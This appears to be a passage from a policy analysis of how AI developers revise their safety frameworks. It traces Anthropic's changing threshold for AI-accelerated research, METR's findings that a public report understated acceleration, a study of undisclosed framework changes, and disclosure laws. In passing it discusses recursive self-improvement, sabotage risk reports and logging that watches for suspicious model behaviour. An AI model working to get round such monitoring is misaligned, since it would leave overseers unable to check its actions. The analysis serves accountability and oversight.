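Competition is also hard to present as something Anthropic learned about later. METR's 2023 proposal for policies of this kind, which Karnofsky helped to develop, already suggested a clause for the case where careful companies slowed down and others rushed forward. Anthropic instead wrote a much narrower exception into version 1.0, so a reader at the time could reasonably have concluded that it had considered competition and decided to bind itself anyway. The ambiguity of the tests is a better reason for changing the policy, because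 Anthropic seems to have discovered it only by running them.

### Was it right to change the policy?

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They compare three courses open to Anthropic. It could have kept its promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to understate how much its own models added to the risk. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

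Williams and Freund still see drawbacks to the revision. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and a report that describes unacceptable risks while justifying a release won't have the same effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding new reports or goals. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on what its rivals do, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

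Anthropic changed the rule before it had declared any model to be over the thresholds that would have required a pause, which counts in its favour. Karnofsky considered waiting until the company needed the escape clause, but feared this would teach other developers that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. However, Anthropic's leaders already expected to reach those thresholds soon, so they had some idea of how the rule would affect them.

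Anthropic disclosed the main change well. It announced the change, published its reasons, and let the person who had led the work explain at length why he wanted it. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke its promises, thanks the company for admitting it in advance. But a complete rewrite can make smaller changes hard to notice. Williams and Freund noticed that radiological and nuclear risks had disappeared from the policy without explanation. The changelog gave each notable change in version 2.0 its own paragraph, but its entry for version 3.0 has only two sentences, one describing the version as a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to the announcement.

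The remaining disagreement is about how harshly to judge Anthropic for revising its policy. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad. If he had known that people would treat loosening the policy as dishonourable, he would have argued for a far less ambitious one in 2023. Cukierman and colleagues described the same effect in exchange-rate policy.

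Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, since the penalty for breaking a rule can be too light as well as too severe. But Anthropic encouraged people to rely on its commitment to pause, so it can't expect them to treat the removal of that commitment as a routine update.

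## How did one AI threshold change between 2023 and 2026?

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and by July 2026 the company had reworded it four times. The threshold drew less attention than Anthropic's announcement that it was dropping its commitment to pause, which people argued about for weeks. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, but by then this no longer obliged the company to pause in most circumstances.

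Developers watch for this ability because it could make every other danger come sooner. If a model does much of the work of building its successor, the successor arrives earlier and can do even more of the work on the next one. This process, called recursive self-improvement, leaves less time to test each model before the company starts relying on it.

### Six versions of the wording

The first version of the policy, in 2023, had no threshold for AI research, but it had tests of autonomy, meant to show whether a model was close to copying itself and surviving without human help. The tests used "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" as a benchmark. Anthropic later replaced them without amending the policy. It considered the new tests stronger, and the policy was ambiguous about whether replacing tests required an amendment.

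Version 2.0 turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that reached the checkpoint would no longer automatically need ASL-3 safeguards, but Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on those safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had decided that these abilities didn't justify ASL-3 at the levels it first considered. Version 2.0 also added the threshold for AI research. Instead of relying on tests named in advance, Anthropic now had to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

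On paper, this put the burden of proof on Anthropic. But the company's own executives judged whether its case was good enough, a judgment that a named pass-or-fail test does not require.

Version 2.1 split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced them. The upper level was a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling (the growth of effective compute) and required safeguards beyond ASL-3.

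| Version | Wording | Measure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No threshold for AI research; autonomy tests only | Tasks named in the policy | ASL-3 safeguards, with a pause if they weren't ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" | Anthropic's case that the model is far from the threshold | Stronger safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: "fully automate entry-level AI research work". Upper level: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | As in 2.0 | Lower level: ASL-3 security and a case about misaligned goals. Upper level: safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
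| 3.0, February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Unclear whether this meant progress or productivity | A set of planned precautions; delay only in two situations involving competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "double the rate of progress" in aggregate capabilities | Comparison with the rate expected without significant help from AI | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same doubling | Comparison with that rate and also with the fastest sustained rate seen without such help | As in 3.0 |

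Version 3.0 removed the lower level. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which followed five weeks later, the threshold is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The first condition is much more demanding than the lower level, which involved replacing one junior member of the research staff. Part of what the lower level covered now falls under a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage becomes plausible. The changelog doesn't list the lower level's removal. The new policy says it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, although Anthropic had just removed an earlier one.

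Readers noticed that "compress two years" of progress into one could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning. According to a footnote, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would bring two years' growth in one, or about 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic wrote on its website that the update didn't significantly change the policy's substance. In the changelog, it was slightly more candid, acknowledging "some substantive changes" to make the threshold fit what it had intended.

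Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change this threshold, but version 3.4 made it harder to reach. Suppose that progress on some index never exceeded 10 points a year before AI began to help, and that other sources of improvement have since weakened. This year's gain is 13 points with AI and would have been 6 without it. Under version 3.1, the rate has more than doubled, since 13 is more than twice 6. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must also compare 13 with the old record of 10, and the threshold isn't met because 13 is less than twice 10.

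Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may continue unchanged. That aim is reasonable, though in the example AI already supplies more than half of the year's progress. The company also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A smaller edit also makes the threshold harder to meet. Under version 3.1, the doubling counted if a continuation of the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration, whereas under version 3.4 the continuation has to seem "likely to lead to" it. The changelog entry gives the general reasoning but doesn't identify this edit, so by the definition used for the council's pilot, the revision was open about one part of the change and vague about another.

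### The tests stop working

While Anthropic was rewording the AI R&D-4 threshold, it was also finding it harder to determine whether a model had reached it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

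When Anthropic launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model that followed. It published the report for Opus 4.6 along with the February statement. The report was close to what the policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower level, so publishing it was a good way to accept part of the consequence without having to settle whether the model had reached the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the policy and dropped the lower level.

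Anthropic had little evidence left to use in its first Risk Report, also from February. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the models scored too near the top of most of the company's autonomy tests for the tests to be informative. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. They probably knew the models better than anyone outside did, but they also worked for the company that would bear the consequence, an arrangement Karnofsky found very uncomfortable.

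Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August, still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had also saturated.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had access to the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version sounds more certain than the private one that the speedup was below 2.

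METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

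METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's complaint concerned what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold", which it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

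Version 3.4 had made the threshold harder to reach only a week before 15 July, which is awkward for Anthropic. The new wording may not have decided the outcome, since the company's estimate was slightly below 2 anyway. But readers of the August report would want to know that the test had changed just before the company applied it. The security standard had similarly changed eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4.

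METR could make its criticism because Anthropic's threshold contains a number. Google DeepMind's framework has an equivalent threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, which included "e.g. 2x" until a later version dropped it. The figure was only an example, not a firm limit. But if an outsider had calculated a speed-up of 1.97 at Google DeepMind, the company would have had to explain why that wasn't substantial. Without the figure, it can decide what "substantially" means after seeing the result.

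Vague wording avoids arguments over whether 1.97 meets a threshold of 2, when nobody can measure the quantity to within even 20%. That would be a good reason to publish a range, or to say how the company will treat a near miss, but it is a poor reason to give no figure at all.

### How fast was Anthropic going?

METR also spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and about 15 interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

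Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

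In informal polls, staff using the best internal model gave a far higher figure, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier. People are bad at estimating their own productivity, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even so, the polls show how much the clarification in version 3.1 mattered. If "compress two years" had meant doubling researchers' productivity, the staff's estimates would have put Anthropic well past the threshold by the summer.

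It is less clear than the headlines suggested whether a doubling of capabilities had been observed by October. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had apparently been crossed. That is the natural reading of "about twice as fast", but the exact wording of version 3.4 leaves more room for doubt.

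The policy's baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. METR compared recent progress with the 19 months before October 2025, but Brinsa points out that part of this period was relatively slow for Anthropic, which would make the later speed-up look bigger.

The other difficulty is that AI didn't cause all of the speed-up. METR's subjective estimate was that it caused about 80%. If progress has doubled, the other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI raised it from 1.2 to 2. AI therefore multiplied the rate by about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. The calculation and its inputs are rough, and a true speed-up of 3 would give a factor of about 2.1, just over a doubling. But a company could accept everything METR found and still argue that it hadn't met the test.

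Outsiders can't settle the matter, because they haven't seen most of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of what they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument, because if the danger is that AI research speeds up, publishing the method could make it worse. The redactions also mean that the public has to take METR's word for the conclusion.

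### Meeting the threshold in advance

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon report its status under its own policy. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 (the document a company files before it sells shares to the public) that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

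A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for its newest released model that the model did not meet the threshold. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) Both statements can be true under the policy's wording. The threshold is met if Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling in the company's rate of progress, rather than in any one model's ability. A released model may also be weaker than those the company is using internally. Still, anyone who read only the system card would have misunderstood where Anthropic stood.

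Anthropic could have waited, because the evidence on observed progress was close enough to argue about for months. Instead, the company relied on the half of the test that went against it. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that people will be franker about crossing a threshold if crossing it doesn't force them to stop. But the August report is evidence against this prediction, because the milder consequence had already been in force for almost six months and the public version was still less frank than the private one. The November statement came five days after METR's review, which may have done as much as the milder consequence to bring it about.

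### What Anthropic had to do, and what it chose to do

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do about models at this threshold. The company will fund unconventional research on protecting its systems from the best-equipped attackers. It will keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It will also assess its models' alignment systematically and build an internal team that is better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its Risk Reports must cover all of this and have at least one outside reviewer. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes these measures as steps the company plans to have taken by the time it reaches the threshold.

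Some of the work began long before November. By April, Anthropic had started the security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

Meeting the threshold also makes a model "highly capable" under the policy. If a Risk Report is heavily redacted, its outside reviewer must then see a version with only the legally necessary redactions. The two rules on delaying development also apply, one when no competitor is close and the other when every competitor is more careful.

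On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two restrictions in the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security against theft and its alignment work. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt.

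The policy required neither of these. Version 3.4 doesn't mention a 14-day wait, and Anthropic didn't present the later training date as a case of either competitor rule. The timing also suggests that the delay wasn't a response to the threshold. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the original S-1, filed on 26 October, already said that Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. Anthropic declared the threshold met two weeks after that filing. The policy does say that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its rules don't cover, so a voluntary delay is consistent with it.

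The critic at techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The 14-day wait also depends on a distinction between capabilities research and safety research that Anthropic draws for itself. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own wait. The critic still accepts that something probably did move, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

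A six-week delay to improve security resembles what the 2023 policy would have called for, and a company deserves some credit for taking one voluntarily. But under the old policy training could resume only once the required security was in place, while the new pause ends when Anthropic thinks it has done enough.

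## How much of the change do AI developers disclose, and what must they disclose by law?

When Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research in July 2026, it explained one edit in its changelog but left out another that also made the threshold harder to meet. In a September 2026 study, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure how often that happens. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with what each developer had published about its revisions. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version. Zhu traced twelve of their revisions line by line and had 710 commitments to compare.

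### From a sentence to a percentage

A commitment here is any statement in which a developer takes on a practice, however weakly. "We will test" and "we may consult" both count, as does "we test every model", because policies often state standing promises in the present tense.

For each commitment in the older version, the coders looked for the passage in the newer one that covered the same subject, even if its position or number had changed. They recorded whether the commitment was unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, or moved to another document or a list of recommendations. If a commitment had become stronger in one way and weaker in another, they recorded it as weaker. Then they listed the new commitments.

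A change is material if it alters at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how firmly the developer binds itself, how much it will disclose, or the consequence. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, because the list fixes what the commitment covers, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" isn't. By that rule, Google DeepMind's removal of "e.g. 2x" from its threshold for AI research might not be material by itself. The coders still recorded a weakening, and the same edit also changed the comparison from 2020–2024 to "historical rates".

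The coders then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There are three possible answers:

- The change is announced if the reader would learn both. Meta's changelog does this for its new default on high-risk models, giving both the old wording and the new.
- It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying what happened to it. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog says "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".
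- It is silent if the account doesn't mention it at all. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog refers to this.

The strict and lenient silent revision rates differ in how they treat the middle group:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

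lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes between the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework and version 2 in 2025. It weakened or removed 30 commitments, strengthened two and added ten. In its own account of the changes, OpenAI announced 18, partially announced 14 and omitted 10. The strict rate of undisclosed changes, which includes those partially announced, is 24 / 42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which counts only the omitted changes, is 10 / 42, or 24%. The partially announced changes make up the difference of 33 percentage points, and a reader of the account would know roughly where to look for them but not what they would find.

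Even the strict rate counts a change to a commitment as announced if an account only names the group the commitment belongs to and says which way the group moved. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. The announcement never mentions deletion, but the change counts as announced because Anthropic wrote that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". A change can also count as announced without a stated reason, so an announced change may not be an open revision.

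### What the count found

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the developer.

| Revision | Words in the account | Items listed | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
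| OpenAI beta to 2 | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 3 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 6 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 291 | 6 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

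Of the 392 changes, 252 (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient reading. Anthropic and Meta account for most of the changes, but that doesn't explain the strict figure, which is 66% when each revision gets equal weight.

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu leaves them out of the rate because there is nothing to compare the text with, but this excludes the developer that disclosed least. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

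Across all twelve revisions, developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened, removed or relocated one. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If those count as strengthening, that share falls to just under half of all changes. Meta, for instance, weakened 11 commitments and added 57. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because losing a commitment to pause may matter more than gaining twenty commitments about documentation.

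Developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, the shares were close, at 33% and 30%. Developers therefore left weakenings out of their accounts about as often as strengthenings, but when they did mention a change, they were more likely to say what had happened if the commitment had grown stronger. For example, when Google DeepMind removed the number from its research threshold, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

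Vaughan's structural secrecy explains why accounts have gaps, but not why the gaps favour the company. Zhu thinks the pattern fits decoupling, an older idea from sociology in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. But the people who write changelogs may highlight the parts they added simply because they are proud of them.

The pattern is also fairly fragile. In Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, all six weakenings but only two of the ten strengthenings were silent on the strict reading. Without that revision, 69% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings would be silent, a gap that chance could easily produce. The test behind the published result (p = 0.022) also treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision are described in the same account, probably by the same authors.

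### Do lists work better than essays?

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is by far the longest in the table, yet two-thirds of the changes were silent on the strict reading. Google DeepMind did best, with six bullet points. Over the eight revisions, the strict rate has a rank correlation of −0.58 with the number of listed items, but only −0.24 with the number of words. (At −1, a longer list would always go with a lower rate.) This may be because a list item has to be about something in particular, whereas a developer writing an essay can defend a general change of direction for pages without mentioning the individual commitments that changed with it.

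Eight revisions are too few to establish this, because a rank correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be significant at 5%. Microsoft listed six items but still left 86% of its changes unmentioned. When Zhu divided the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover, the correlation shrank to −0.13, which is not what one would expect if listing items reduced the share of changes left unmentioned. Accounts in list form did have a lower strict rate than accounts in prose, 61% against 70%, but that difference could also be due to chance.

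The stronger evidence for listing changes comes from revisions where the developer showed every edit. Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its eight revisions. Zhu traced one of these, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. A reader with only the changelog and the website entry would have missed two of them on the strict reading.

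A redline always scores zero on this measure, which makes redlines look better than they are. The redline for version 3.1 marks 15 passages, six of them editorial. Nothing indicates which edits matter, and no Anthropic document gives the direction of two of the five changes. Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision.

### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only person who coded the commitments. A Claude model coded them first, following a written codebook. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. Three new runs of the same model differed from at least one of Zhu's codes in 249 rows, so Zhu reread those rows, had fresh copies of the model code them blind, and settled the remaining disagreements.

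As a check, two other Claude models also coded a sample of fifty commitments. They nearly always agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction. Their agreement on whether the developer had announced it was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions with this statistic. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

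Agreement between models shows that they can apply the codebook consistently, but not that the codebook is right or that a human would read a changelog the same way. Anthropic made all the models, and 165 of the 392 changes behind the main rates come from its own revisions. The results don't look like favouritism, since 103 of Anthropic's 117 changes to existing commitments are weakenings in the final codes. A few human coders, or a rival's model, would still have been a better check.

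Rereading the disputed rows lowered the strict rate from 67% to 64% and the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. It moved about 80 changes from silent to partially announced, so the lenient rate depends heavily on how much credit a vague changelog line deserves.

Both rates also depend on how finely the coders divide the text. Suppose a developer announces one change and rewrites one paragraph without mentioning it. Half of the changes are silent if the paragraph counts as one commitment, but three-quarters are if it counts as three. Zhu recalculated the rates by section, counting a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, and got 49% and 20%. If a section instead counts as silent when most of its changes are, the strict rate is 58%.

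The strict result is about half to two-thirds, depending on the unit. Nobody knows whether that is high for a document of this kind, because nobody has applied the measure to other regulated standards. The figures for clinical trials don't help much, since they give the share of trials with at least one undisclosed change, and all eight revisions have at least one.

In the study's favour, Zhu has released its coding sheet, which gives the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each code. A developer that thinks a change was announced can point to the relevant row and sentence.

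### What a snapshot misses

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

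Two developers revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were doing their study, so the researchers could compare versions. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted documents, and it had changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately to "may notify". Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues allow that some changes like these may reflect learning, or may affect only what a company writes down and not what it does. But they object that outsiders can't easily tell which without a changelog and stated reasons for the changes.

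Their tables show only changes that lowered a score, so a reader of the tables alone would think every change was a weakening. Zhu traced the same two revisions more fully and found 17 weakenings in each, but also ten strengthenings in xAI's and seven in Google DeepMind's.

The two studies emphasize different things about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and both are right. Stelling's team cites it as proof that a more transparent revision is feasible, because Anthropic explained its reasoning at length. Zhu, on a strict reading, counts 58 of its 86 material changes as silent. Anthropic thoroughly explained why it was dropping its commitment to pause, but the explanation didn't mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

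### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly asked developers to explain their changes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced by the online archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer is large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million the year before. It must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

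The act doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. Zhu's test applies to each commitment, but the act refers to a modification of the framework, so a company could argue that a dozen small edits don't add up to a material modification.

The 30-day period also seems to start when the developer changes the rule, so a developer might be able to adopt a looser rule, release a model under it, and publish the rule afterwards. But a court might hold that the published version binds the developer until it publishes a new one.

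Only the attorney general can sue, and can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the act covers. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework, but not for weakening it beforehand if it publishes the new text and a justification on time. The act also prohibits a developer from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A changelog that described a weakening of the framework as a strengthening might break that rule, but one that omitted the weakening would be harder to challenge.

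In the European Union, developers can show they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). According to the law firm Kennedys, signatories must reassess their framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think something has materially undermined its adequacy. According to Zhu, each update needs a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, and the developer must give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

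This duty is stronger than California's, since "how" at least calls for the content of the change. But only the AI Office is guaranteed to see that information, and the public may see less. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), METR's sample policy based on the Code and SB 53, has a section for a changelog, but its summary promises the public only summaries of the framework and of the reports on each model.

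New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, which closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, on the New York State Senate's website, repeats almost word for word California's requirement to publish a justification within 30 days. Like California's law, it doesn't define "material modification". A first violation can cost $1 million and each later one $3 million.

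| | What a revision requires | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The new framework and a justification, if the modification is material | 30 days | The public |
| EU Code of Practice | The updated framework, with a changelog of how and why it changed | 5 business days | The AI Office |
| New York, RAISE Act | The new framework and a justification, if the modification is material | 30 days | The public |

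New York's act differs most in setting up an office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, that can write rules and consider further publication requirements. The office could also make developers send it their frameworks. It could probably use these powers to ask for a list of changes without a new law.

Enforcement is at an early stage. The European Commission could not enforce its rules until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, and that the new office has opened registration for large developers. A research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review the frameworks that companies submit, according to The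 Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The federal government may also challenge the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that an executive order directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

There is no sign yet that the duty to justify changes has made developers more specific. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed after. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law made things worse, and it may not cover all six companies behind them.

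### Should developers have to list every change?

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text.

Anthropic promises a changelog in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which closely follows the wording of California's SB 53, although the act doesn't require one. In June 2026 the company recorded there that it had revised its threshold for automated research "to better reflect the underlying threat model". The entry identifies what changed and includes a reason, which is more than many accounts in the study provide. But readers can't tell whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach, and they can't check the earlier versions because Anthropic has withdrawn them from the site that hosts the document.

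Listing every change wouldn't take much work. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had 86 changes, the most in the study. At 40 words each, a complete list would take about 3,400 words, a quarter of what Anthropic published to explain that version. The staff who redraft a policy are also in the best position to know what they changed.

Deciding what belongs on the list would be harder. Zhu and the models often disagreed about how to classify an announcement, and lawyers whose company could be fined would disagree more. A cautious company might list even trivial edits. Zhu recognises this risk and gives the example of a developer that publishes a redline without flagging the material edits. If the developer had rewritten the whole document, nearly every line of the redline could be marked.

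It may also be unclear from a developer's description whether a change weakened or strengthened a commitment. Of the 230 weakenings in the study, 54 also strengthened the commitment in some way, and a developer would naturally describe those by what they strengthened. A regulator could ask for the old and new wording side by side, as in Willroth and Atherton's table for changes to a registered study, so that readers could judge this for themselves.

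Zhu's study is evidence that outsiders can do most of the work of identifying changes, and a language model can compare two versions of a policy in minutes, so it is fair to ask whether developers need a duty to list their changes. But outsiders can't supply the reason for each change, and they can't compare versions if the old text is gone. Publishing its own list also makes a developer accountable, because a regulator can ask why the list is wrong if it contains errors.

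Auditors would also benefit. The Paypers reports that Illinois will require independent audits of developers' compliance from 2027. An auditor who checks a company against its current framework will find it compliant with a commitment it weakened the month before, unless somebody points out the change.

The proposal's most serious drawback is that developers who expect to publish a list of everything they have weakened have a reason to promise less at the start, or to make their promises too vague to weaken. The study couldn't measure this effect. The silent revision rate would then fall while the frameworks got worse. Regulators who adopt the proposal would therefore need to keep scoring what the frameworks contain, as Stelling's team did, as well as checking how they change.

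## Which records let an outsider tell open revision from silent drift?

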